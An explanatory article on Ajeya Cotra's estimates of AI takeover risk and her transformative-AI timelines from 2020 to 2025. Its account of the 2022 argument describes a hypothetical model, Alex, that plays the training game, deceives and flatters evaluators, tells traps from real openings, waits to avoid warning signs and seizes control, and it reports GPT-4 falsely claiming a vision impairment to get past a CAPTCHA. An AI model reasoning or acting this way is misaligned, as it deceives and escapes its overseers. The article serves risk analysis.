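# Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the probability of AI takeover

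## What the estimates measure, and Cotra's views before 2022

Ajeya Cotra researches the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and is best known for forecasts of when it will arrive. Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, in July 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' January 2021 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. At the time of the interview, Cotra was a senior research analyst working on AI and on how the foundation should divide its money among causes. By October 2022 Cotra was a senior researcher, according to Wiblin (2022), *What should I ask Ajeya Cotra*. Cotra later led the foundation's grantmaking in technical AI safety, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. The foundation has since renamed itself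 Coefficient Giving, and Cotra has moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where Cotra is a member of technical staff, according to Robert Wiblin.

Cotra's best-known statement about danger, from July 2022, is that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. People often repeat it without the assumptions or confuse it with Cotra's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive.

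### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans and keep humans from regaining it, but they don't necessarily kill everyone. A reader of the 2022 post asked why a godlike AI would bother to take over from weak humans. Cotra replied that an AI with such abilities might well leave Earth alone, since it would give up very little by doing so. Conflict would come earlier, while people could still physically destroy the datacenters the AIs ran on. AIs that had decided to escape human control would then in effect be at war with humanity. Cotra thought that securing control would probably involve some violence, though perhaps no more than when technologically stronger groups of humans conquered weaker ones.

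The term "existential catastrophe" covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a takeover that left people alive but powerless could still qualify. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) said that Open Philanthropy hoped to prevent extinction and other existential catastrophes, and to turn "okay" futures into very good ones. Cotra was unsure how much weight each aim deserved.

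Estimates of AI risk can differ greatly depending on which outcome they measure. AI Impacts' list of published figures, *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, reproduces a breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford for the period to 2100. Wildeford put 13% on a rogue AI making itself the sole world power and 1% on a rogue AI killing everyone. Wildeford's total for existential catastrophe from AI was about 25%, because it also included cases in which a group of humans uses AI to take over the world, or in which people abuse animals or digital minds on a vast scale. Wildeford has since revised these figures.

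### Conditional probabilities, overall probabilities and timelines

A conditional probability is the chance of an outcome if stated assumptions hold. An overall probability counts every possible course of events, including those in which people see the danger and prevent it. If A stands for the assumptions, the two are related as follows:

P(takeover) = P(A) × P(takeover | A) + P(not A) × P(takeover | not A)

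The 2022 claim concerns only P(takeover | A), which Cotra put above one half. The overall probability of takeover must therefore be more than half of P(A). If the assumptions had a 10% chance of holding, for example, the claim would imply only that the overall probability is above 5%.

An estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, illustrates the gap. He estimated existential risk from AI by 2070 in six steps, which AI Impacts lists. Each percentage assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

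| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that would, yet the latter look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
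| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. The first five steps, which come closest to a takeover, multiply to 5.4%. Someone who quoted the 40% of the fifth step as Carlsmith's estimate of disaster would overstate it more than sevenfold. (Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in 2022.)

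Assumptions about prevention matter just as much. In a single conversation in 2019, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% if nobody worked on safety, 30–40% with a middling effort and 10–20% with the best effort.

Timelines, meaning forecasts of when transformative AI or a similar milestone will arrive, are another separate matter. They directly affect only the first step in Carlsmith's scheme. If Carlsmith had been certain that the systems would be feasible by 2070, the 65% for that step would have become 100%, and the total would have risen from about 5% to about 8%. Earlier arrival might also raise the probabilities of the later steps by leaving less time to prepare, but that needs a separate argument.

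### The Biological Anchors forecast

Most of the numbers Cotra published in 2020 and 2021 are timelines. They come from a September 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which was meant to help Open Philanthropy decide how urgent AI risk was compared with other causes. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and the foundation wanted firmer grounds for that claim before it expanded its giving.

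Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, discussed the method with Cotra in a May 2021 interview. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future by speeding up science and technology. Cotra's working test was economic growth ten times as fast as today's, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a model that could cause this, and when someone could afford it.

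Cotra's report starts from the human brain, which Carlsmith had estimated to perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need to be about ten times larger, since human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The report then gives six "anchors" for the computation needed to train such a model. The lowest is the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second over some thirty years). The highest is the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over more than a billion years of evolution. Three in between extrapolate from existing neural networks and range, very roughly, from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. They differ mainly in how long a model must act before it learns whether it has succeeded. This could be the time it takes to guess one word or to work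 through an hour-long mathematics problem. The sixth anchor starts from the amount of information in the human genome.

Cotra then weighted the anchors, calling this the most subjective part of the exercise, and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and willingness to spend. The model gave a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and about 80% by 2100.

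The inputs to this calculation are all quantities of computation, prices or budgets, and the output is a date. None of these concerns what such a system would try to do or whether anyone could control it, so the model cannot produce a probability of takeover.

In January 2021 Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was between 12% and 15%, down from a guess of 20–25% before the project, and that the median fell somewhere between 2050 and 2060 depending on the day. Four months later, changing inputs in the spreadsheet while talking to Filan, Cotra read off about 20% for 2036. That figure rose to 25% if spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half, and fell to 12% if algorithms stopped improving. The figure of about 15% in other accounts is consistent with these interviews. They don't support the 50% chance by 2036 that an interviewer attributed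 to Cotra in 2023, which would have meant a median about fifteen years earlier than any Cotra gave in them. Cotra later moved the forecast to earlier dates.

### What Cotra said about the danger in 2021

Cotra was much less quantitative about the danger itself. During the question session of early 2021, a reader asked Cotra to suppose that transformative AI had been built by 2025 and to say what had happened. Cotra guessed that a program good at writing code had rapidly trained more powerful successors, and that the risks would then include "the AI forcibly taking control of most of the world's resources". Cotra gave no probability for this takeover and thought the scenario very unlikely, since the spreadsheet gave transformative AI about a 3% chance of arriving within five years. Cotra expected a more gradual course, with economic growth passing 10% a year before it reached 30%, and had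 not thought deeply about the sudden one.

When asked which research would most help in choosing between causes, Cotra named forecasting work that included "trying to estimate the magnitude of risk from AI". So Cotra still saw the size of the risk as an open research question. Cotra also doubted that facts alone would settle it soon, because in Cotra's experience most of the large and lasting disagreements about timelines and the magnitude of AI risk came from how much weight people's intuitions gave to different considerations, and those intuitions are slow to change.

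In the AXRP interview, Cotra discussed how hard it is to make AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment), which an overall estimate would have had to take into account. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on language models that already knew more than the people supervising them. For instance, a model might be able to give better legal advice than a layperson could judge, and researchers would try to get honest help from it instead of a guess at what someone on the internet would write. Cotra told Filan that the first reasonable approach might work if carried out carefully, with well-trained human judges and other models picking out what the judges most need to see. Alignment might instead need one or more major new ideas, and Cotra did not say which was more likely. Cotra's essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published the same year, is about this difficulty,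 which is also central to the 2022 argument.

The estimates also depend on how well people respond. The COVID-19 pandemic had made Cotra somewhat more pessimistic about this, though Cotra had not expected governments to impose lockdowns at all and took it as a good sign that whole societies could coordinate on such a large sacrifice. The pandemic also made Cotra think more about a kind of failure in which the whole world watches the problem and cares intensely, but still responds in a way that is barely better than doing nothing. Most of the failures Cotra imagined still began with people never caring enough.

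The interview also covered warning signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, had argued that there would be no clear warning before someone trained a model capable of causing human extinction. Cotra found this far from obvious and hoped that researchers could agree in advance on measurable triggers for a pause or stricter safety rules. Two of the suggested triggers were a model's understanding of its own training process and its ability to contribute to AI research. If such triggers worked, they would lower the overall probability of takeover but would not change estimates that assume nobody acts. Cotra does not give a probability of takeover or existential catastrophe in the interview.

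### The estimate recorded in 2021

A 2021 remark suggests that Cotra had nonetheless given a figure somewhere. Discussing a survey of 44 researchers, the compiler of a database of existential risk estimates wrote that the survey's numbers seemed "a little higher than Cotra's estimate". The remark does not give the estimate's figure, wording or date.

Michael Aird built the database in connection with the research group Convergence Analysis. Aird (2020) kept overall and conditional estimates on separate sheets. In the version of 20 May 2020, the overall estimates for AI include about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord, for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 50% from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, but none from Cotra. That version is older than the remark, so Aird may have added an entry afterwards. But the AI Impacts list, which draws heavily on the database and was still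 changing in December 2023, has no entry for Cotra either. No first-hand source for the estimate is known, nor is any statement from 2020 or 2021 in which Cotra gives an overall probability of AI takeover.

Placing Cotra a little below the survey's median answers of 20% and 30% would give a poor estimate of her probability of AI takeover, because neither of the survey's two questions was about takeover. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would lose most of its value, in one question because humanity had done too little technical safety research and in the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The compiler also cautioned that most of the estimates were not directly comparable, and Aird repeated in the May 2023 version of the database that it is often hard to tell precisely what someone was estimating, or under what conditions.

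## The July 2022 argument that takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions

The Biological Anchors report was about when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published in July 2022, asked what such a system would do. The post's central claim is that "humanity is more likely than not to be taken over by misaligned AI", meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, if three assumptions all hold:

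- AI companies race forward. They try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and they don't pause before the models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) scales far. HFDT means training one model on many hard tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The rewards come from human judgments and other measures of performance. The assumption is that larger models and harder tasks are enough to take this method to models that advance science and technology on their own, and then further still.
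- The safety effort is naive. Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra assumed all three without asserting that they were true. Cotra found it plausible enough that HFDT scales far to examine that case, but did not defend the assumption in the post. Cotra adopted the other two for the sake of analysis, "not because I believe they are true". People discussing the likelihood of takeover tended to drift towards how people would respond to warning signs, and whether they would build such dangerous systems at all. Cotra wanted to set those questions aside and work out what would happen if nobody did anything special, so that Holden Karnofsky could discuss what might help in later posts.

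Even so, Cotra didn't consider these two assumptions far-fetched. Many safety researchers hoped that companies would push ahead until their models became dangerous and then slow down. Cotra was substantially less optimistic. She expected that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race ahead and that everyone else would feel pressure to beat them. The least cautious developers would then set the pace, and the safety effort might be naive in effect. On this view the assumptions tend to hold or fail together, so multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were independent would understate the chance that all three hold.

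### Magma and Alex

The argument is a story in which an invented company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do the work that scientists and engineers do at a computer. Cotra often imagined this happening in the late 2020s but thought the exact scenario very unlikely. Cotra mainly expected slower progress, with more specialized models that keep learning over years of use, and put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%. The simple version was easier to explain, and Cotra thought its reasoning would mostly apply to more realistic ones. The most important possible exception was a world that already had models almost as capable as Alex, since these might supervise Alex better than people could.

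Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate people working at a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust Alex to collect as much reward as possible by the end of each episode, which is a long string of observations and actions. Alex might earn reward for solving olympiad mathematics problems quickly, for writing code that reviewers like, or for giving business advice that sounds sensible and turns out well. In some games, Magma might offer an apparent chance to cheat unnoticed, and give much less reward for winning that way than for losing honestly. Cotra called this the baseline form of HFDT because developers already used all the basic techniques in 2022.

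Magma also wants Alex to be safe. When its researchers catch a deceptive answer, they change the training data or the rewards, retrain the model and check on fresh examples whether the behavior has stopped. Cotra expected that eventually no test Magma could set up would show Alex lying, breaking the law or doing harm. The training would also fix most everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech or the careless deletion of a codebase, and a company that cared about safety in general could deploy Alex in good conscience.

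By the end of training, Alex has a broad understanding of the world and can make creative plans for long-term goals. Cotra treated these abilities as premises, reasoning that a company racing forward would want them and that a model facing many unfamiliar tasks does better with general understanding than with memorized tricks.

Cotra inferred from these premises that Alex would have a high degree of situational awareness, meaning that it would understand that it is a model in training, and how its training and its overseers work. Much of its reward comes from people, so its training data contain many clues about what people look for and what they miss. Magma also wants Alex to do machine learning research, and Magma's staff would probably teach Alex about its own situation to make it a better assistant. Cotra compared Alex to a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay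 grades.

Alex would then learn to play the training game, which means behaving in ways that look good to overseers while knowingly disregarding their intent where that earns more reward. Cotra asks readers to imagine that the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s. If Alex had worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would have earned more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. Magma's evaluators would presumably have blind spots too. Alex could also flatter them, or improve the results they notice at the expense of ones they don't, such as a supply chain's resistance to rare shortages. None of this would be catastrophic in the laboratory, where people still have control, but it matters because Alex has probably learned a strategy other than plain honesty and obedience.

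According to the post's *Appendices*, the obvious remedies would change how Alex plays the training game but wouldn't stop it from playing. If Magma hired wiser evaluators, Alex would learn to please them. If Magma set traps, Alex would learn to judge which opportunities were traps. For example, it might find a security flaw that depends on facts about hardware that no human knows, and could then be fairly sure that no human had planted it. Even if Magma removed every situation in which deception earns more reward than honesty, honesty would only earn as much reward as playing the training game.

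Then Magma deploys Alex, perhaps as hundreds of thousands or millions of copies connected to the internet. The copies do research much faster than people could, and their results pay for more computers and produce better versions of Alex, which do still more research. Cotra compared Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge Alex's individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off. At some stage Alex could take control and expect to keep it, and Cotra argued that it would do so.

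### Why the conclusion does not depend on a desire for reward

Suppose that Alex does care about reward. What counts as reward is ambiguous once Alex is deployed, but Cotra argued that most interpretations would give it a reason to take control. If Alex wants a high number in a Magma datacenter, it could seize the datacenter and edit the number. If it wants certain people to enter a high number, it could take them hostage. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it could control everything they see. One reader pointed out that controlling a datacenter is much easier than controlling humanity, but people would try to retake the datacenter and record a very negative reward, so Alex would need the power to stop them.

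The post gives no formula for when Alex would make its attempt, but the reasoning compares expected rewards. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then Alex does better by trying when:

*p* × (reward after success) + (1 − *p*) × (reward after failure) > reward for continued obedience

As Alex becomes more capable, *p* rises. The formula also helps to explain why punishing early warning signs would select for patience. If, for illustration, the rewards are 100 for success, 90 for obedience and 0 for failure, an attempt is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 90%. If Magma catches a clumsy attempt and responds, as the naive safety assumption implies, by changing the reward for failure to −100, the threshold rises to 95%. Alex still has a reason to take over, but it waits for a better opportunity and gives researchers fewer warning signs in the meantime. No penalty can deter an attempt that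 is certain to succeed, because nobody could impose it afterwards. Cotra concluded that penalties would teach Alex to avoid only the bad actions that people could plausibly discover and punish later.

Alex might instead have ended up with other motives. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people want companionship, money and prestige. Training might likewise leave Alex with desires only loosely connected to reward. Cotra compared Magma to people trying to control an advanced alien species by rewarding and punishing the aliens, choosing which ones to keep, and altering their minds. Whatever the aliens wanted, they could probably get more of it if they were free of human control.

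The main exception is an Alex that truly wants to help people. Cotra thought this possible but saw no reason to expect it. A helpful Alex that pursued its goal straightforwardly would earn less reward than one that manipulated its evaluators, so training would push it towards manipulation too. By the end of training, it would behave the same way in the laboratory as an Alex with a quite different aim, and the rewards would not favor the helpful one. Cotra argued that moral scruples wouldn't be enough to prevent a takeover either, since people under another group's near-total control would not need to be psychopaths to rebel.

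This part of the argument is weaker than the part about the training game. It's hard to dispute that a biased judge rewards some lies, and the post gives plausible examples. It's a much bigger leap to conclude that Alex would develop an aim so ambitious that it would overthrow humanity to achieve it. A model could flatter its evaluators out of habit and have no goal beyond its current task.

### Objections and replies

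Some researchers think that gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model so that it scores better, would produce honesty more readily than deception, because a deceptive model must keep track of both what it believes and what it pretends to believe. Cotra conceded in the *Appendices* that this could be enough to make models honest if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception. But she expected it to earn significantly less, and noted that people lie despite the effort when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do.

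A related suggestion is that Alex might pick up an aversion to cheating early on, while cheating is still easy to catch, as children learn not to steal. Cotra replied in the *Appendices* that Alex could just as well pick up a taste for novelty or any other trait that went with early success. Alex also would not start reinforcement learning as an impressionable child, since it would already have read a great deal about how such training works. Others pointed out that gradient descent has often worked better in practice than theory suggested it should. Cotra answered that it works well at finding models that get high reward, and that the worry is about cases where the behavior that gets high reward is not good behavior.

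Peter McCluskey, a commenter on the post, thought that Alex would probably be short-sighted, because a company in a hurry would favor training that it could finish quickly. A model that cares only about the next hour has little reason to attempt a takeover. Cotra replied that Magma could reward Alex immediately based on its best guess, then revise the reward as the consequences became clear (*All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*). This would not slow training, and it would teach the long-range planning that Magma wants, but it would also favor models that care about much later outcomes. McCluskey accepted that this might make Alex care about outcomes months ahead, which he called somewhat close to what a major danger would require. Cotra's reply depends on Magma choosing to train this way, which she considered the default, though she recognized that others might disagree.

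Another objection is that reward need not become the model's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would take the reward for eating pizza over the pizza. Turner argued that the common kinds of reinforcement learning do not tend to produce reward optimizers. In a comment on Cotra's post, Turner asked why neuroscientists don't wire up their own heads, since they know that stimulating the brain directly can produce more reward. Another commenter added that a model can see a gold coin or a finish line before it acts but gets the reward only afterwards, so training is more likely to make it pursue the coin or finish line than the reward.

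Cotra replied that the claim was about behavior. Models with many different psychologies could play the training game, including ones that don't value reward for its own sake, and training would filter out models that didn't play. Cotra was agnostic about which psychology Alex would have. When a commenter objected that the pressure to care about reward would be weak once a model had learned to do what people want, Cotra answered that the pressure to manipulate evaluators a little more would never stop.

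This reply preserves the claim about the training game but makes the takeover harder to predict. If Alex could have almost any motive, the forecast depends on the general idea that power helps satisfy almost any motive. Richard Ngo, another researcher, argued in the same discussion that predicting what a model will do in a new situation requires reasoning about its motives, and that it could simply have learned human values. Cotra had described reward-seeking as the best case one could plausibly hope for, but withdrew this as oversimplified. Alex might generalize "incorrectly" from its training in a way that happened to be good for people. Cotra thought it unwise to count on this, but neither side had a way to measure how likely it was.

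### What evidence would have changed Cotra's mind

The *Appendices* say that a flaw in the reasoning was most likely to change Cotra's mind. Experiments on 2022 models could do little to change it, because those models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. Cotra offered a deliberately extreme analogy. If aliens learned that a human spaceship would land on their planet in ten years, they couldn't find out much about the danger by experimenting on mice. Cotra thought small models were more informative than the mice, but was still "fairly unmoved" by the experiments researchers had cited.

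One kind of result would have counted, if researchers could produce it many times in different areas. They would:

1. show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing the color red;
2. describe further training that ought to favor using it, such as a reward for approaching red objects;
3. predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects;
4. show that the prediction is correct.

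Success would mean people understood how gradient descent departs from what earns the most reward, and could perhaps rely on such a departure to keep a model honest. Cotra expected even optimists to find this very hard. The test is a fair answer to those who say honesty is natural, but a much weaker one to Turner's objection, because a model could approach every red object in training, exactly as the rewards encourage, and still not want reward.

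Ordinary safety tests would not settle the matter either. Cotra pointed out that if researchers trained out bad behaviors until they found no more, this could mean that the problem was solved, as optimists would conclude, or that the model had learned to anticipate the tests. A clean record therefore wouldn't prove that a model was safe. For the same reason, almost no reassuring result would refute Cotra's argument, so its support has to come from the reasoning itself, and several of the steps are matters of judgment. Cotra repeatedly called it "brittle" to bet that gradient descent's tendencies would happen to favor people. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, which may be prudent when the stakes are so high, but it isn't evidence that the probability of takeover is above one half.

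Cotra does not calculate the probability of takeover under the three assumptions. In the post's scenario, takeover requires an AI called Alex to understand its situation, play the training game, want control once it is deployed, and succeed in taking it. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before, which is a fair reading of "likely", the chance of all four would be 41%. Cotra may well have thought some steps were close to certain, but she gave no separate figures and wrote that she was not confident that "even this narrow claim is right".

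### From the conditional claim to an overall probability

A reader could accept everything in the story and still think takeover unlikely if they doubted that its assumptions would hold. One machine learning researcher who commented on the post, for example, put the chance that baseline HFDT could produce a model able to automate science at approximately zero.

The post gives neither the chance that the assumptions hold nor the chance of takeover if they don't, so it fixes no overall probability. The following inputs are invented and are not Cotra's:

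| | Chance of this case | Chance of takeover in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| At least one fails | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% |

Takeover is more likely than not in the first row, as the post claims, yet the overall probability is 30%.

Real estimates can show the same gap. In 2023, Paul Christiano, whom Cotra credits as the greatest influence on her views about alignment, put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. This included 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds. In the discussion that followed, he estimated that the 15% would rise to about 50% if people made no effort to avoid takeover. He therefore expected people's actual efforts to remove most of the risk in the no-effort case. He warned that "no effort" was seriously ambiguous and that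 readers should treat all the figures as very rough. His condition also differs from Cotra's, which allows for a good deal of everyday safety work and assumes that HFDT scales far.

Cotra also gave an overall figure in the comments under the 2022 post. Replying to a reader who found the post's attitude to experiments close to despair, Cotra wrote that alignment research was not hopeless and that "my personal probability of doom from AI is something like 25%". This is the earliest known first-hand figure of its kind from Cotra. People who quote "more likely than not" without the assumptions imply a probability at least twice as high. If "doom" meant takeover, the comment and the post together would imply that Cotra thought the three assumptions were less than 50% likely to all hold. But the comment doesn't define "doom", and Cotra may have meant extinction or some other existential catastrophe.

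## From 2023 to 2025: earlier arrival, but less pessimism than before

In late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expected transformative AI sooner than she had in 2020. The interviewer had read in one of her unpublished documents that her probability of things going extremely poorly had fallen somewhat, and asked whether this was still true. Cotra replied that the estimate was noisy, but that her belief that AI might drive humanity extinct was still "lower than my peak level".

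She didn't say how high the peak was, when she reached it or how far she had come down, so the 25% "probability of doom" in her 2022 comment could have been the peak or an estimate from before or after it. The question was about things going extremely poorly and her answer was about extinction, and neither is the same as takeover.

### How far the timelines moved

Much of the change in Cotra's timelines dates from the summer of 2022. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published that August, she wrote that her median estimate in 2020 had been about 2050 and that her timelines had since become considerably shorter.

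| Probability of transformative AI | Reached by, in the 2020 forecast | Reached by, in the August 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 had risen from 12–15% in January 2021 to 35%. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared her new median in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked him to add that Cotra also gave about 15% by 2030, in case people concluded that they were safe until 2040.

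The most important reason for the change was that Cotra lowered her bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build the more capable ones. For example, if people were ten years away from building an AI scientist and suddenly acquired AI developers that made the field ten times as productive, they would then be only one year away.

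A commenter objected that AI research is often limited more by computing power than by labor, in which case automating the labor would speed it up much less. Another pointed out that the forecast rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only one point a year, which seemed a strangely sudden drop. Cotra answered that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on training from a low base and could not do so forever. If the boom ended without transformative AI, each later year would add less probability. She expected all the numbers to be volatile.

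In March 2023 Cotra gave a range instead of a median, saying that transformative abilities might be a few years away or more than fifteen, with a smaller chance that the whole approach would stall and they would take even longer. The timing depended largely on whether models that were already superhuman at some short tasks could do work that takes a person several days. Cotra said that people fill in a web form or click the right button with about 99.99% accuracy, while models managed perhaps 80 or 90% on many tasks. Signing up for an online service might take twenty such steps. A model that cannot recover from mistakes would complete all twenty about 12% of the time at 90% accuracy, and almost always at 99.99%.

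### Two reasons for less pessimism

Cotra had expected the public to be less cautious about powerful AI than it turned out to be. In her view, the typical person in 2023 found it a lot to take in and thought that perhaps everyone should slow down. Academic researchers she had failed to interest in AI safety two years earlier now seemed willing to move into it in large numbers. Cotra had started a blog about AI risk, *Planned Obsolescence*, with the journalist Kelsey Piper. In May she explained how AI could lead to a doomsday scenario on an episode of The New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, *The Surgeon General’s Social Media Warning + A.I.’s Existential Risks* (2023).

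This matters because Cotra had thought in 2022 that someone would probably race ahead and that others would feel forced to follow. A worried public gives politicians and companies a reason to hold back but doesn't make them do so. In 2023, Cotra knew of no organized effort devoted solely to slowing AI down.

She had also thought about alignment research in more detail and found more helpful options than she had previously recognized. Later in the interview, she described several. Developers could reward a model for proposing plans that people understand, instead of for results. A model rewarded for making money might learn to fake the accounts, but it would struggle to include that in a plan that a person has to approve. Developers could also reward a second copy of the model for finding flaws in the plan, and use simpler programs to watch for unusual activity inside the network.

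These methods prevent a model from using good strategies that it can't explain. Cotra pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo often made strong moves that baffled experts. She wanted researchers to make the safer methods nearly as productive as the dangerous ones, because otherwise she expected companies to face great pressure to abandon them.

Both developments could lower the overall probability of takeover without affecting the claim that takeover is more likely than not under the three assumptions of 2022. Public caution makes companies less likely to race forward with only a naive safety effort. Better alignment methods let companies go beyond that naive effort, and they also reduce the danger if the assumptions don't hold.

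The invented figures from the discussion of the 2022 post show how this works. A 40% chance that the assumptions hold, with a 60% chance of takeover if they do and a 10% chance if they don't, gave 30% overall. Suppose the 60% stays the same. If public caution lowers the chance that the assumptions hold to 30%, the overall probability falls to 25%. If better methods also halve the chance of takeover when the assumptions don't hold, from 10% to 5%, it falls to 21.5%. Earlier arrival raises the risk because it leaves less time to develop those methods, and Cotra didn't say how much she allowed for this. She was still worried, and said near the end of the interview that "overall, I'm kind of terrified".

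### The stories Cotra rejected

Cotra also said she didn't believe some common stories about misaligned AI. In one, AI is brilliant at physics but doesn't understand what people want, so a household robot that finds no ham in the fridge cooks the cat. As in 2022, she worried that AI would understand people well enough to deceive them.

She also thought an AI could be dangerous without having one simple goal, such as filling the future with paperclips. AIs might have messy and inconsistent desires, as people do, and still not want humans in charge. Evidence that a model's desires are inconsistent would therefore not show that it is safe.

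Her other two disagreements were more hopeful. Cotra thought it less and less likely that a single company would stumble on a crucial insight and produce a vastly superhuman system almost overnight, as some people expected, because several companies already had powerful models and these were spreading through the economy. She expected at least some intermediate systems between GPT-4 and one that could take over, though perhaps only a couple, and thought AI might still go from roughly human to far superhuman ability within months. She also disagreed with those who believed that any AI capable of excellent science would have to pursue long-term goals. She thought it might not even be very hard to build one without such goals, but developers would have to make the effort, and she wasn't sure they would have the time or the will.

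She was much less certain about how training shapes a model's motives. Some researchers think even one mistaken reward in 10,000 will favor a model that exploits the mistake over an honest one. Others think that if a model learns an aversion to cheating early in training, the aversion will last. Cotra had already considered this objection in 2022. She said these views lead to very different estimates of risk, and that there was little experimental work to decide between them. She suggested testing this by training a model that starts weaker than its overseer and becomes stronger, and varying how often the overseer makes mistakes.

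By then, Cotra was skeptical of purely conceptual arguments about what AI systems would want, unless someone was trying to turn them into experiments or mathematics. Her own 2022 argument relies heavily on such reasoning. She didn't withdraw it, but her skepticism is a good reason to treat "more likely than not" as a judgment that experiments might overturn.

Researchers made more progress on measuring what models could do. ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether an early version of GPT-4 could set up a copy of itself on a rented computer. A person carried out the steps it proposed and reported the results. To get past a test meant to keep out automated programs, the model hired a worker online. When the worker asked whether it was an AI, it falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The model still could not complete the whole task reliably. Cotra said the reason not to worry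 about takeover so far was that models weren't good enough to achieve it. Once they were, she wanted developers to have to show that their models would not try, but nobody yet had a convincing test of that.

### Crunch time and the companies' plan

80,000 Hours interviewed Cotra again on 20 October 2025 and released the episode in February 2026. She now thought that in the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. In 2022 she had given a 35% chance that transformative AI, a lower bar, would arrive by 2036, so her timelines had shortened again. They were still longer than many people's. At a conference the year before the interview, a moderator had asked a panel of about ten whether AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight panelists raised their hands, but Cotra did not.

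The interview was largely about crunch time, the period in which AI may rapidly speed up its own development. Cotra thought progress that would otherwise take ten or twenty years might then take one or two years, or even six months. On the default path, there might be only about twelve months between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say in their public safety plans that AI will do more and more of the safety work. In 2023 Cotra described a similar strategy, in which people align a system just capable enough to take over alignment research, and that system works out how to align its successors. By 2025 she wanted to direct AI labor to a wider range of protective work during crunch time. AI could find and fix security flaws before criminals exploited them, prepare defenses against new diseases,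 and help rival countries negotiate.

Many people who worry about AI dismiss this plan because it relies on AI to remove a danger that AI creates. Cotra replied that societies have often used technology this way. For example, cars help criminals escape, but they also help the police chase them. She was "fundamentally fairly optimistic" about using early systems to manage the risks from the next generation, and that generation to manage the risks from the one after.

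The plan works only if there is a period when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but people can still control it. Cotra thought this period would have to last at least six months or so, even if nobody slowed down, and that people would have to notice when it was approaching. They might miss it if the leading company kept its best models to itself. She therefore wanted companies to publish their highest internal test scores every three months, along with the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. She also wanted to know about any case where a model had lied to staff about something important and covered it up.

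AI must also have the right skills. A system might be very good at making AI learn more efficiently but useless for anything else, and AI could then advance quickly towards superintelligence without helping people with safety. Cotra thought AI could help early with much technical safety work because it resembles ordinary AI research, but she was less confident about policy and moral philosophy. She thought people should start building factories and stockpiles of protective equipment before crunch time because these take a long time to build.

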